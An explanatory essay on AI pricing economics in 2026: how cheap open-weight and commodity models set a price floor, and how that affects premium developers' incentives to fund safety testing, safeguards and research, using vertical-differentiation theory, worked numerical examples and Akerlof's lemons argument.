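# How cheap commodity AI models affect incentives to invest in model safety

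## What is the price floor in AI, and what does safety spending buy?

Companies that develop large AI models sell the use of them, usually at a price per unit of text. Since 2024 some capable models have become very cheap. Many of these are open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters so anyone can run, alter or resell them. A business that gets adequate work from a cheap model has little reason to pay much more for another, so cheap models hold down the prices of the rest. Developers also spend money on safety. They test models, filter dangerous requests, pay researchers, and sometimes hold back a finished model. Safety is one part of a model's quality, and economists have long studied how price competition affects quality, but their theory gives no single answer for AI. Pressure on prices could lead developers to cut safety work or to offer something the cheap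 models lack. The effect may also differ between developers of the cheapest models, the most advanced models and those in between.

*China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) describes a choice that Li Jianian, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, faced in 2026. Li had been using Claude Code, a programming tool from the American developer Anthropic. He then installed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on his own server and gave it some of the same work. He judged it on a par with Claude for around 70 percent of his daily tasks. Zhipu charged $4.40 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of GLM-5.2's output, while Anthropic charged $10 for the same amount from Claude Sonnet 5. Li weighed performance against cost, as most buyers would. His case raises the question of whether the safety of either model could have changed his mind, and how much Anthropic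 would have had to spend to change it.

### The price floor

The price floor is the price of the cheapest model that is good enough for a task, not a legal minimum price. It differs from task to task, and a good enough model must also meet the buyer's rules about data and suppliers. GLM-5.2 is good enough for 70 percent of Li's work, and what he pays for it is his price floor for that work. It sets no floor for the rest, which it cannot do as well as he needs.

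The floor caps the price of every better model. Suppose a task is worth V to the buyer when the better model does it and v when the cheap one does it. The cheap model costs f and the better one costs p. The buyer chooses the better model only if it leaves at least as much value after payment, that is, if V − p is at least v − f. Rearranging gives the limit:

highest price = floor price + the buyer's value for the quality gap

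The quality gap, V − v, is the difference in what the two models are worth to this buyer. Improvements this buyer does not care about add nothing to the price.

Anthropic's *Pricing* works through a one-hour coding session in which the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. The tokens cost $0.50 on Claude Opus 5.5. They would cost $1.00 on Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable model on general sale, and about two cents at the off-peak rates of V4 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If V4 Flash can do the job, a customer has reason to choose Fable only if its better work is worth at least about 98 cents more per session. For a programmer whose time costs $60 an hour, saving about one minute would cover the difference. Even when the price floor is very low, a developer can therefore charge much more for a model, but only if its quality is really higher.

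By the same arithmetic, the most this buyer would pay for Fable would fall by two cents if V4 Flash became free, and by 49 cents if V4 Flash improved enough to halve the gap. Once cheap models cost pennies, improvements in them therefore put much more pressure on the prices of better models than further price cuts do.

The floor also affects what buyers who never switch pay. A seller who knows that a customer could leave has to give that customer some reason to stay. Sellers also post one list price for everybody, so when they lower it to keep the customers most tempted by a cheap model, customers who never thought of trying one pay less too. Anthropic had announced that Sonnet 5's introductory output price of $10 would rise to $15 after August 31, 2026. It then dropped the increase, a decision Liu links to competition from Chinese models, and every Sonnet customer went on paying $10. Axios'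 *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that competition from cheap Chinese open-weight models was pushing OpenAI and Anthropic to show that their own models were worth the extra cost.

The formula gives a maximum price, but actual prices can be lower because premium developers also compete with each other. If two expensive models can both do a task that no cheap model can do, competition between their developers still limits the price.

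### Tokens, tiers and prices in late 2026

DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines a token as the smallest unit of text a model recognizes, which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes about 2,500 tokens and a research paper about 125,000. Sellers commonly charge three to five times as much for output tokens, which the model writes, as for input tokens, which it reads. Many models also produce reasoning tokens as they work through a problem before answering. Sellers usually bill these as output, and *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes them as an intermediate product, like parts in a factory.

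The market has roughly three tiers. Premium models are the most capable and sell well above the cost of running them. Commodity models sell at or near that cost, and many interchangeable suppliers offer them. Mid-tier models fall between the two in price and capability. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the company's prices for late November 2026. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, compares the cheaper end of the market in September. OpenAI also sells a small model, GPT-6 Luna, and Doubleword, a hosting company, sells access to DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

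| Tier | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Price from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | Anthropic |
| Premium | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | OpenAI |
| Middle | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | Anthropic |
| Middle | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | Anthropic |
| Middle | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | OpenAI |
| Middle | GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 | Franzen |
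| Commodity | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | Franzen |
| Commodity | Claude Haiku 5.5, short prompts | $0.10 | $0.50 | Anthropic |
| Commodity | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | OpenAI |
| Commodity | DeepSeek V4 Flash, from Doubleword | $0.09 | $0.18 | Doubleword |

These categories overlap. Haiku and Luna are priced like commodity models, but only their developers can offer the weights. Opus 5.5 is near the top of the middle tier and matches Fable on some tests. Open weights do not guarantee a low price. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* expected in July to become open-weight, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is expensive to run. In September it sold for $3 and $15.

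A lower price per token also doesn't always make a finished job cheaper. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) compares two models on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a programming change is good enough to merge into a real project. Fable 5.2 on its "High" setting cost an average of $6.72 per task. Opus 5.5, at half the price per token, cost $12.82 on its "Max" setting for a nearly identical score. But a model with a lower token price can cost much less for agents, programs in which a model works through many steps and rereads the same material each time. Sellers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed. Rereading the same 500,000 tokens a hundred times would cost about $10 on Opus 5.5 and about 15 cents on V4.1 Flash at off-peak rates.

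Customers use cheap models for much of the text they process but spend much of their money on expensive ones. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many sellers, eight of the ten models that processed the most text in the month to August 2026 were Chinese, according to Liu. Yet Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories.

### How the floor has moved

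*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) offers the broadest statistical account of these prices. Du, an economist at Wuhan University, recorded the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter on March 28, 2026. These data show how prices varied across models that day, but not how they changed over time. To measure trends, Du collected 60 prices by hand, dating back to June 2020, from vendors' pages, OpenRouter and industry reports.

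Du sorted the models into economy, middle and flagship tiers and fitted an exponential decay curve, P(t) = P₀e^(−λt), to the prices in each. The estimated time for prices to halve, ln 2 / λ, was 1.10 years for the economy tier and 1.55 years for the middle tier. Du found no clear decline in flagship prices.

The curves fit the prices poorly, even in the tiers where prices clearly fell. R², the share of the variation in prices that a curve accounts for, was 0.19 for the economy tier, 0.31 for the middle tier and 0.03 for flagships. The half-lives are therefore rough averages and are of little use for predicting what any one model will cost next year. Du also defined the tiers partly by price, which would tend to make flagship prices look flat. A flagship is a model whose input costs more than $5 per million tokens, so one that drops to $4 leaves the tier. Du did not apply this rule strictly,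 because the example of the middle tier's decline starts with GPT-4 at $30.

Du also checked for a change in the trend using a Chow test, which measures whether separate lines before and after a date fit the data clearly better than a single line. The strongest break fell in May 2024 (F = 5.74, p = 0.005). That date was picked as the best of many, so the p-value overstates the evidence, and only 16 of the 60 prices come before the break. The date is still plausible, because around then OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5, against $30 for GPT-4, and DeepSeek entered with V2 at $0.14. Du interprets the break as the point where competition replaced technical progress as the main force on prices. The data cannot really separate the two, since DeepSeek's low price was itself partly a technical achievement.

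In late 2024 OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, an early reasoning model. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 arrived in early 2025 at $0.55. Du concludes from this episode that the earlier premium reflected market power more than cost, and that open models cap rivals' prices. But although R1 had caught up with o1, OpenAI sold o3, a better model, for $10 that spring.

In autumn 2026, a capable cheap model costs around ten cents per million input tokens, about what Google charged for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The nominal price floor has barely moved since then, but the models sold at that price have improved enormously. DeepSeek compares V4.1 Flash with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which cost $4 and $5 per million input tokens. Franzen notes that early outside tests supported this comparison more on value for money than on ability. In the premium tier, Fable costs 20 percent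 less than the version it replaced. Mills (2026) reports in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that open-weight competition is pushing the top developers as a group to compete on cost.

### Who supplies the commodity tier

Two kinds of company sell access to commodity models. Developers such as DeepSeek train a model, publish its weights and also sell access to it. Hosting firms download the weights, run them on their own or rented chips and sell access to the same model. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* says that "[d]ifferent companies host the same model," and OpenRouter customers can use a setting called "Floor" to send each request to the cheapest host.

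In August 2026, DeepSeek announced higher prices for its V4 models, as *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* (Moon, 2026) reported. The price of V4 Flash on DeepSeek's own service rose from $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output to $0.22 and $0.66, and to double those new prices at peak hours. The price floor would have risen too if DeepSeek had been the only seller, but Doubleword lists the same July version of V4 Flash that DeepSeek sells at $0.09 and $0.18, below even DeepSeek's old price. Doubleword mainly handles work that can wait, and limits how much of it runs in real time. Not every host charges less than the developer. DeepInfra's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists that model at $0.30 and $1.20, the same as DeepSeek's own peak rate. Prices can also change sharply from one day to the next. *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (overfeed.news, 2026) recorded V4 Flash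 on OpenRouter at $0.13 for input on December 3 and $0.045 on December 4.

Hosts never paid to train the model, so they don't need to recover that cost. Competition among them can push the price down to roughly what chips, electricity and staff cost. The price floor therefore covers little or none of the work done on the model before its release, including any safety work.

### What safety spending buys

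Safety spending is the money, computing power, staff time and delay that a developer accepts to make a model less likely to cause harm. Developers spend on testing before release and on training, for instance to teach a model to refuse to help with weapons or to stop when it meets a restriction. They also run safeguards, such as filters that check each request, for as long as customers use the model, and they fund research into better methods for all of this. When safety work delays a release, the developer loses the sales it would have made in the meantime.

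How a cheap rival affects any of these depends partly on whether the cost is fixed or per-use. A developer pays a fixed cost once, whatever the sales, and a per-use cost every time someone uses the model. Per-use costs raise the lowest price at which a seller can stay in business. Developers have to recover fixed costs from what they earn above running costs, so the amount they need per token depends on volume. He et al. put OpenRouter's traffic at 27 trillion tokens a week in March 2026, or about 1,400 trillion a year. A $10 million safety program spread over that volume would add less than one cent per million tokens. A developer with a hundredth of the volume would need 71 cents per million tokens, more than DeepSeek charges off-peak for V4 Flash's output. Publishing weights makes fixed costs harder to recover, because a developer earns nothing from the tokens that other hosts sell.

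The incentive to spend on safety also depends on whether buyers can see the results. A customer notices within a day if a model writes bad code, but could use the same model for years without learning whether it would help someone make a pathogen or behave differently in a situation that testers never tried.

A model that does not delete its user's files protects the buyer, while one that refuses to help a hacker protects the hacker's targets. Those targets are neither buyer nor seller, so economists call harm to them third-party harm. In the price formula, V is the value to the buyer alone, so safety work raises the price a seller can charge for a model only as far as buyers can see that work and care about the result.

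| Kind of spending | Fixed or per-use | Visible or hidden | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fixed | Everyday behavior is visible, rare failures are hidden | Buyers and third parties |
| Testing before release | Fixed, for each new model | Reports are visible, their thoroughness is hard to judge | Buyers and third parties |
| Safeguards in operation | Mostly per-use | Refusals and data rules are visible, blocked attacks are hidden | Mostly third parties |
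| Research | Fixed | Mostly hidden | Everyone, including rivals if published |
| Delay | Fixed, for each release | The wait is visible, its effect on risk is hidden | Mostly third parties |

Operating safeguards is the only kind of safety spending with a published running cost. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are filters that aim to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering dangerous questions. The first version raised computing costs by 23.7 percent, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, while the newer one adds about 1 percent. Much of the saving comes from reusing calculations the main model has already made. Anthropic found that an earlier approach, using a separate model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to filter requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, added about 25 percent to computing costs.

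The difference between 24 percent and 1 percent could decide whether a seller in the commodity tier adds the safeguard. A host with almost no margin that added a quarter to its costs would lose every customer who routes to the cheapest supplier. One percent is far smaller than the daily swings in V4 Flash's price. But the 1 percent figure comes from Anthropic's own models, and a separate filter takes up a larger share of the cost when the model it guards is small. The figure also leaves out the staff who investigate alerts and the fixed cost of building the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the new version, reports more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system. This fixed spending on research and testing brought down the per-use cost, and since Anthropic published the method, competitors can use it without having paid for the work.

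Safeguards sometimes make a model worse for buyers. The first classifiers made Claude refuse 0.38 percent more harmless requests. The newer system refuses 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, which few customers would notice. Data retention rules may bother businesses more. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days to catch attacks that unfold over many requests, and VKTR suggested that this could reduce adoption in regulated industries. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that when the company updated those models in September, it adjusted its safety interventions and added privacy safeguards for business users. For such customers, a safeguard can reduce the quality advantage of Anthropic's models over a cheap model that they run on their own servers, as Li does, because no outside company then keeps their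 data.

Anthropic charges nothing extra for safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.2, which is for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, and Franzen lists both at the same price. OpenAI charges twice as much for GPT-6 Cyber, a restricted model for security work, as for GPT-6 Astra. The two OpenAI models may differ in more than their safeguards, but the price difference suggests that some customers will pay extra for abilities that a developer would not offer to the general public.

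Delay is the hardest cost to estimate. In spring 2026 Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for its first Mythos model and limited it to a handful of organizations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company released a version for general use less than three months later, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Anthropic gave up wider sales during those months. Such a wait costs more when cheap models are improving quickly, because the finished model's quality lead over them shrinks before its release and it will sell for less.

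## If buyers can see quality, does a cheap rival raise or lower the best quality on sale?

Economists use the term vertical differentiation for competition between products that all buyers would rank in the same order if prices were equal. AI models roughly fit, since few customers would turn down a more capable and safer model at the same price. If buyers can see how good each product is, as the theory assumes, a cheap rival usually has little effect on the best quality on sale until it becomes good enough to drive the better seller out. But a rival that is much cheaper to run, or that copies other sellers' improvements, can lower the best quality, and one that chooses its own quality and price to make a profit can raise it slightly.

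### Why sellers choose different qualities

Most later work follows the description of buyers in *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978). Each buyer has a taste for quality, t, and gains t × q − p from a product of quality q at price p. A buyer with twice the taste would pay twice as much for the same improvement. In a competitive market, every quality sells at cost, and each buyer picks the level at which one more unit of quality would cost what it is worth to them.

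A single seller, by contrast, can profit by making its cheap version worse, because it can then charge more for its expensive one. Suppose two buyers have tastes of 3 and 4, each values a product at taste times quality, and a product of quality q costs q²/2 to make. In a competitive market they would buy qualities 3 and 4. A monopolist would like to charge the second buyer 16 for quality 4, the full amount it is worth to that buyer. But if the monopolist also sells quality 3 to the first buyer for 9, the second buyer could buy that instead and gain 3, so the monopolist can charge at most 13 for quality 4. If it cuts the cheaper version to quality 2 and sells it for 6, it can charge 14 for the better one, and its total profit rises from 9.5 to 10.

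A commodity tier limits this tactic because buyers can get a decent cheap product elsewhere. In this model, competition improves the cheap end, but the buyer with the strongest taste for quality gets quality 4 whether one seller or many supply the market. That result depends on the exact form of buyers' tastes. de Meza (1997), in *Product diversity under monopoly*, found that under a mild change to Mussa and Rosen's assumption, a monopoly can offer higher top quality than a competitive industry would.

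*Price competition, quality and income disparities* (Jaskold Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) added a second seller. It took the two qualities as given and showed how prices depend on the quality difference and on the spread of buyers' incomes. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) let sellers choose their qualities. Sellers in this model decide whether to enter the market, then choose a quality, then set a price. Price comes last because a seller can change it at any time, while changing the product takes longer.

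If two sellers choose the same quality, each can win all the customers by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls to cost. If the qualities differ, the seller of the better product does best by charging a high price and leaving the buyers who won't pay it to its rival. Shaked and Sutton proved that both sellers earn more as the better product improves. The seller of the worse product has a reason to stay behind, because catching up would start a price war.

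A third seller would end this arrangement. Shaked and Sutton assumed that the richest buyer has between two and four times the income of the poorest, which leaves room for only two products. With three sellers, the one with the worst product would have no customers, so all three would choose the highest possible quality and competition would drive the price to zero. The third seller can foresee this, so even a tiny entry cost keeps it out.

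### Why only a few sellers can charge more than cost

The limit of two arises because competition among sellers of the best products pushes their prices so low that even the poorest buyer would rather pay for one of those products than take a worse one for free. In the proof, the income at which buyers switch to the next better product more than doubles with each step up in quality, and the highest income must be more than double the last switching point. So if the richest buyer has less than four times the income of the poorest, the market has room for at most two products. If the richest has less than eight times as much, the limit is three, and each further doubling raises it by one.

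Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, extended this to products that cost something to make. The number of sellers that can charge more than their running costs stays limited as long as those costs rise only slowly with quality. They expected this in industries where better quality comes mainly from research. Once the market reaches the limit, more customers or lower fixed costs don't make room for another such seller. Any number of identical sellers can still offer the lowest quality at cost, while a few others sell something better. This closely resembles the AI market, where many hosts sell the same open-weight models and a few developers sell better ones.

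The limit on the number of sellers depends on buyers being fairly similar in what they will pay for quality. *Natural Oligopoly with an Unlimited Number of Firms* presents a model in which buyers differ enough that the number of sellers grows with the market. If some buyers will pay almost nothing for quality, the limit can disappear altogether, because there is always room for a slightly worse product at the bottom of the range. Buyers of AI range from students to banks, so price competition alone may not keep the number of developers small. But training a model also has a large fixed cost, which developers in the middle of the range have trouble covering.

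### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Buyers' taste for quality, t, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the market has size 1. The commodity tier sells a model of quality s0 at cost. One premium developer sells a model of quality s, which costs the same to run, for m more than the commodity price.

A buyer chooses the premium model if the extra quality is worth the extra price, that is, if t × (s − s0) is at least m. The share of buyers who do so is 1 − m/(s − s0), so the developer earns

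m × (1 − m/(s − s0))

before fixed costs. It earns most by setting m at half the quality gap. Half the buyers then choose the premium model, and earnings are (s − s0)/4.

One more unit of quality therefore adds 1/4 to earnings, because the developer can charge half a unit more to half the market. A better cheap model reduces the developer's total earnings but doesn't change how much each further unit of quality adds.

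Suppose that developing a model of quality s has a fixed cost of s²/2. The marginal cost of quality is then s, and the developer stops improving the model when s reaches 0.25. Its profit is 0.03125 − s0/4, which falls to zero when s0 reaches 0.125.

| Commodity quality | Premium quality | Price above the floor | Earnings before fixed cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
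| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.019 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.038 | 0.006 |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Above 0.125 | None | – | – | – |

As the cheap model improves, the premium developer's price and profit fall, but the quality of its model stays the same until it leaves the market. The best quality on sale then drops by half. In practice the developer would leave later, because once it has trained a model, it will keep selling it as long as the price covers the running cost. It will leave only when it has to decide whether to pay for the next model.

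The assumption that tastes are evenly spread affects only the figure of 1/4. With any other spread, the developer can still double its extra price and keep the same customers if the quality gap doubles, so each unit of quality adds a constant amount to its revenue.

A different description of demand gives a similar answer. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, assume that each customer needs some minimum quality and has no use for a model below it. Their analysis has a single seller. If a free rival of quality s0 joined that market, it would take every customer whose minimum is s0 or lower. The premium developer would lose revenue but still have a reason to improve its model, because improving it would win customers whose minimum is just above its current quality, and the free rival cannot serve them either.

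A middle-tier developer is in a much weaker position. If the example also includes a developer with a quality between s0 and 0.25 and the same fixed-cost formula, the price floor limits what it can charge, and the premium developer competes for its best customers. Even if the commodity tier's quality is zero, the middle-tier developer can make a profit of only about 0.0015, compared with 0.024 for the premium developer. The middle-tier developer's profit disappears once the commodity tier reaches a quality of about 0.03, less than a quarter of the level that drives out the premium developer. A middle-tier developer could last longer if it can reach its quality at a lower cost than the formula gives, for instance by learning from a better model.

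### When the better model costs more to run

The example assumed equal running costs, but better AI models often cost more to run. In Hao and Merrill's accounting, a developer can improve a model by training it on more text, which adds a fixed cost, or by making it larger, which also raises the computing cost of every token it sells.

Suppose the premium model costs d more per use than the commodity model, and call the quality gap G. The developer's best earnings before fixed costs become (G − d)²/(4G), and one more unit of quality adds

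(1 − d²/G²)/4

With a gap G of 1, the return to quality is 0.24 when d is 0.2 and 0.16 when d is 0.6. (This gap is larger than the one in the table, but the return depends only on the ratio of d to G.) The share of buyers who choose the premium model falls from 40 to 20 percent, so the developer sells each improvement to fewer people. Sales fall by half but the return falls by only a third, because the remaining customers care most about quality.

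In this version, progress in cheap models does weaken the incentive to improve the premium one. If the cheap model becomes cheaper to run, d rises, and if it becomes better, G shrinks. But the effect is limited. With the fixed cost from the earlier example, the premium developer's quality falls at most a ninth below 0.25 before its profit runs out. The main danger from a cheap rival is still that the premium developer leaves the market.

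Safeguards that run on every request add to d, while safety training and testing do not. Motta (1993), in *Endogenous Quality Choice*, analyzed one market in which quality requires fixed spending and another in which it raises the cost of each unit, and found that in both, sellers choose different qualities from one another. For safety, the type of cost becomes important as the market grows. Suppose the gap is 1, d is 0.2, and buyers value a safeguard as much as a small amount, a, of extra quality. If the safeguard has a fixed cost, it adds about 0.24a to earnings before that cost is subtracted, and ten times as much in a market ten times the size. In a large enough market, it will pay for itself even if each buyer values it only a little. If it instead costs k per use, it pays for itself only when k is less than 0.6a, its value to the least keen premium customer, whatever the size of the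 market.

Safety that costs money per use is therefore harder to sustain than fixed safety work. A per-use cost pushes the developer's price up and drives some customers away, while spending the same total on a fixed program gives it no reason to change its price. The per-use cost also reduces the reward for every other improvement, because it adds to the developer's cost disadvantage. The difference matters most for safeguards that customers hardly value. If customers do value a safeguard, the effect is partly offset. When d rises to 0.6, the least keen remaining customer cares more about quality, and a safeguard is profitable as long as it costs less than 0.8a. Research can also turn a per-use cost into a fixed one, as it did with Anthropic's classifiers.

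### Rivals that set their own quality and price

So far we have assumed that the cheap model's price equals its running cost, which is reasonable for open-weight models that many hosts sell. But a developer that keeps control of its cheap model can charge more than that and choose the quality that earns it the most.

Motta's fixed-cost version covers two sellers of this kind. Brécard (2009), in *On production costs in vertical differentiation models*, reports the outcome for the same tastes and fixed costs as in the example. The better seller chooses a quality of 0.2533, about 1 percent higher than the 0.25 that a seller without a rival would choose, and the other seller chooses 0.0482. When the better seller raises its quality further above its rival's, the rival faces less competition and raises its price, which lets the better seller charge more too. A commodity tier's price cannot rise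 in this way because competition holds it at cost.

The better seller makes a profit of 0.024 in this case. It would make 0.031 with no rival, and 0.019 if a commodity tier sold the same quality of 0.0482 at cost. A cheap rival with some control over its price therefore reduces the better seller's profit less than many hosts selling at cost would.

A rival raises the best quality on sale by more when its own quality is closer to the best. Liao (2008), in *A Note on Market Coverage in Vertical Differentiation Models with Fixed Costs*, gives a formula for the better seller's best response to any lower quality. Against a rival with half its quality, the better seller would choose a quality of about 0.28 and still make a small profit. A commodity tier of the same quality as that rival, 0.14, would have driven the better seller out.

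Brécard asked what happens when both sellers also have the same running cost, as they might if a minimum quality standard required the same safeguard of everyone. A running cost of 0.008 reduces the top quality only from 0.2533 to 0.2521, but it eliminates the cheap seller's profit because that seller charges only about 0.015. A safeguard that everyone has to run can therefore hurt the premium developer's cheap rivals most, even though they benefit when only the premium developer runs it.

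These economic models give each seller one product, but premium developers also sell cheaper AI models. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2024), in *Screening in Digital Monopolies*, study digital goods, for which a seller pays to develop its best version and can then copy it or produce worse versions at no cost. When several firms compete in their model, any quality the second-best firm can offer becomes free, so the leader earns money only from the quality it has beyond that. As in the worked example, a rival's quality affects whether a firm should invest, but not how much it should invest if it does.

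Yet the best quality on sale can be lower than under monopoly if several firms invest at the same time. None of them knows whether it will come out ahead, and those that fall behind lose everything they spent. Dall'Ara and Sartori show that each firm then chooses its investment at random, between zero and the monopoly level. With two firms and the numbers from the worked example, each would be equally likely to choose any quality from 0 to 0.25. The better of the two would average 0.167, a third below the monopoly level, and on average neither would make a profit. In another possible outcome, only one firm invests, and it produces the monopoly quality. In this analysis, competition between developers for the lead does more to reduce the best quality than a cheap AI model already on the market.

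Copying reduces the incentive more directly. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which copies much of its ability at low cost. Suppose the cheap model picks up half of every improvement in the premium model. Each unit of premium quality then widens the gap by only half a unit and adds 1/8 to earnings instead of 1/4. The premium developer stays in the market but chooses a quality of 0.125 instead of 0.25, and its profit falls by three quarters. A cheap rival that improves through its own research does not have this effect, because it would have improved whatever the premium developer did.

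### Choosing between capability and safety

The economic models above mostly treat quality as one quantity, but a developer has to divide its spending between making an AI model more capable and making it safer. Rivals may copy one kind of improvement faster than the other. An improvement earns extra money only until cheap models have it too, so its value to the developer depends on how much buyers care about it and how long the lead lasts.

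Suppose a developer has another million dollars to spend. Let w be the value that buyers place on the safety it could buy, divided by the value they place on the capability it could buy. Ignoring running costs, and treating a dollar next year as equal to a dollar now, safety is the better investment when

w × life of a safety lead > life of a capability lead

If rivals took six months to copy a gain in capability and two years to copy a gain in safety, investing in safety would pay better as long as w was above one quarter, so it could be the better investment even if buyers cared much less about safety than about capability. If both leads lasted six months, w would have to be above one.

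Capability leads can be short. DeepSeek's R1, for example, caught up with OpenAI's o1 within months. It is harder to judge how long a safety lead lasts. Some safety work depends on experienced staff and records of past attacks, which a rival cannot get by distilling a model. But a rival can quickly adopt any published safety method.

The two sides of the formula are also connected. A safety lead may last a long time because rivals see no money in copying it, in which case w is probably low. If buyers started to pay a lot for safety, cheap developers would have more reason to catch up, and the lead would shorten. Safety is the most profitable way to stand out when buyers value it and rivals cannot copy it. A long lead is worth much less if rivals could copy it but choose not to.

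Buyers may also disagree about how much safety matters. A hospital and a game studio would probably rank the same two models differently if one was safer and the other more capable. Barigozzi and Ma (2018) study two firms that each choose the levels of many qualities, when buyers' tastes for different qualities are independent of one another. In such a market, one developer could lead on safety and another on capability, and both could avoid a price war without either having the better model overall.

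Philippe Aghion and co-authors argued in 2005 that some firms innovate to escape competition. In their account, a firm decides whether to innovate by comparing its profit afterward with its profit if it does nothing. Competition sharply reduces the profit of a firm that is level with its rivals, so getting ahead becomes more attractive. A firm that has fallen behind may stop trying to catch up, because competition reduces the reward for doing so. They concluded that moderate competition could produce more innovation than very weak or very strong competition.

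The worked example supports only part of this argument. Lower profits alone give the premium developer no reason to choose a higher quality, since the next improvement adds 1/4 to its earnings with or without a cheap rival. It has an extra reason only when a rival responds by raising its own price, as in Motta's model. The example shows more clearly that firms that have fallen behind are discouraged, because the middle-tier developer gives up long before the premium one. For safety, the escape argument is most useful when a developer is choosing what to improve. A developer under pressure in capability should look for a kind of quality that its rivals will be slow to match, and safety could be one if customers will pay for it.

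### Hidden quality and harm to others

All of these results require buyers to recognize better quality. If two models look equally safe, the developer that spent more on safety bears the extra cost without earning more. For safety that buyers cannot see, w is zero, so even a permanent lead earns the developer nothing.

The economic models also leave out harm to third parties. Suppose a safeguard prevents $100 of harm, $10 to the customer and $90 to other people. The customer will pay at most $10 for it, even if the developer clearly demonstrates that it works. If the safeguard costs $30, the developer loses money by adding it, although society would gain $70. A developer with no rivals would face the same loss, so competition from a cheap AI model does not cause it. Higher prices for premium models would not by themselves make the safeguard profitable.

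## What changes when buyers cannot tell how safe a model is?

Customers who cannot see how safe a model is can still reward safety indirectly, by staying with developers that have a good record and leaving any that are found to have cut corners. The threat of losing customers works only if a careful developer earns more than its costs, because otherwise it loses nothing when they leave. Cheap models limit that profit. Whether they undermine safety depends largely on how long cut corners would stay hidden and what customers do when they find out.

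### Why so much of a model's safety is hidden

Buyers can check some qualities of a product before they pay. They learn others, which economists call experience qualities, through use. A few remain hard to judge even after years of use, and Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives safety features as an example. Much of an AI model's safety is just as hard to judge.

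Buyers have difficulty learning about rare failures from experience. Suppose one model does something seriously harmful once in a million requests, and a less safe model does so twice. A business that sends 1,000 requests a day would use the safer model for nearly three years, on average, before the first failure. After one year, 69 percent of such businesses would have seen no failure with the safer model, compared with 48 percent with the less safe one. A customer therefore learns very little from a year without failures. A thousand businesses could easily tell the two models apart by pooling their records, but they would have to notice each failure and be willing to report it.

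Safety also depends on circumstances that may not have arisen yet. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, note that safety is harder to measure and communicate than accuracy because it varies with context, unusual cases and deliberate attacks. They add that sellers can advertise favorable test results and say less about safety risks. When a model helps a criminal, the harm falls on strangers, so the model's other customers may never hear about it.

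### How careless sellers can drive out careful ones

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how hidden quality can destroy a market. In his example, the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every sale could make both better off. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars have the same price. If that price is 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the best of the remaining cars then leave the market. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody buys.

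Much the same thing can happen with AI models, even though developers choose how safe to make them, while the quality of Akerlof's cars is fixed. Suppose several developers sell equally capable models, and supplying a million tokens costs $2 without safety work and $3 with it. Commodity models of the same capability sell for $2, and everyone knows they are made without safety work. Customers would pay $1.50 more for a model with safety work if they could recognize one, so the work is worth more than the $1 it costs.

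If customers cannot tell which developers are careful, they will pay only what a model is worth on average. If a careless developer's model is worth $2 to them and a careful developer's is worth $3.50, they will pay at most $2.90 when 60 percent of developers are careful. Careful developers, who spend $3 per sale, then lose 10 cents each time, so some leave or stop being careful. When their share drops to 40 percent, customers will pay only $2.60. This continues until the price is $2 and no careful developers remain.

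The price would cover the cost of safety if at least two thirds of developers were careful. But each careful developer could then save $1 per sale by skimping on safety, with almost no effect on the average safety that customers pay for. Akerlof observed that in such markets the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group rather than to the seller who provides it. A developer with no cheap rivals could charge more and more easily afford the extra $1, but it would have no more reason to spend it on safety.

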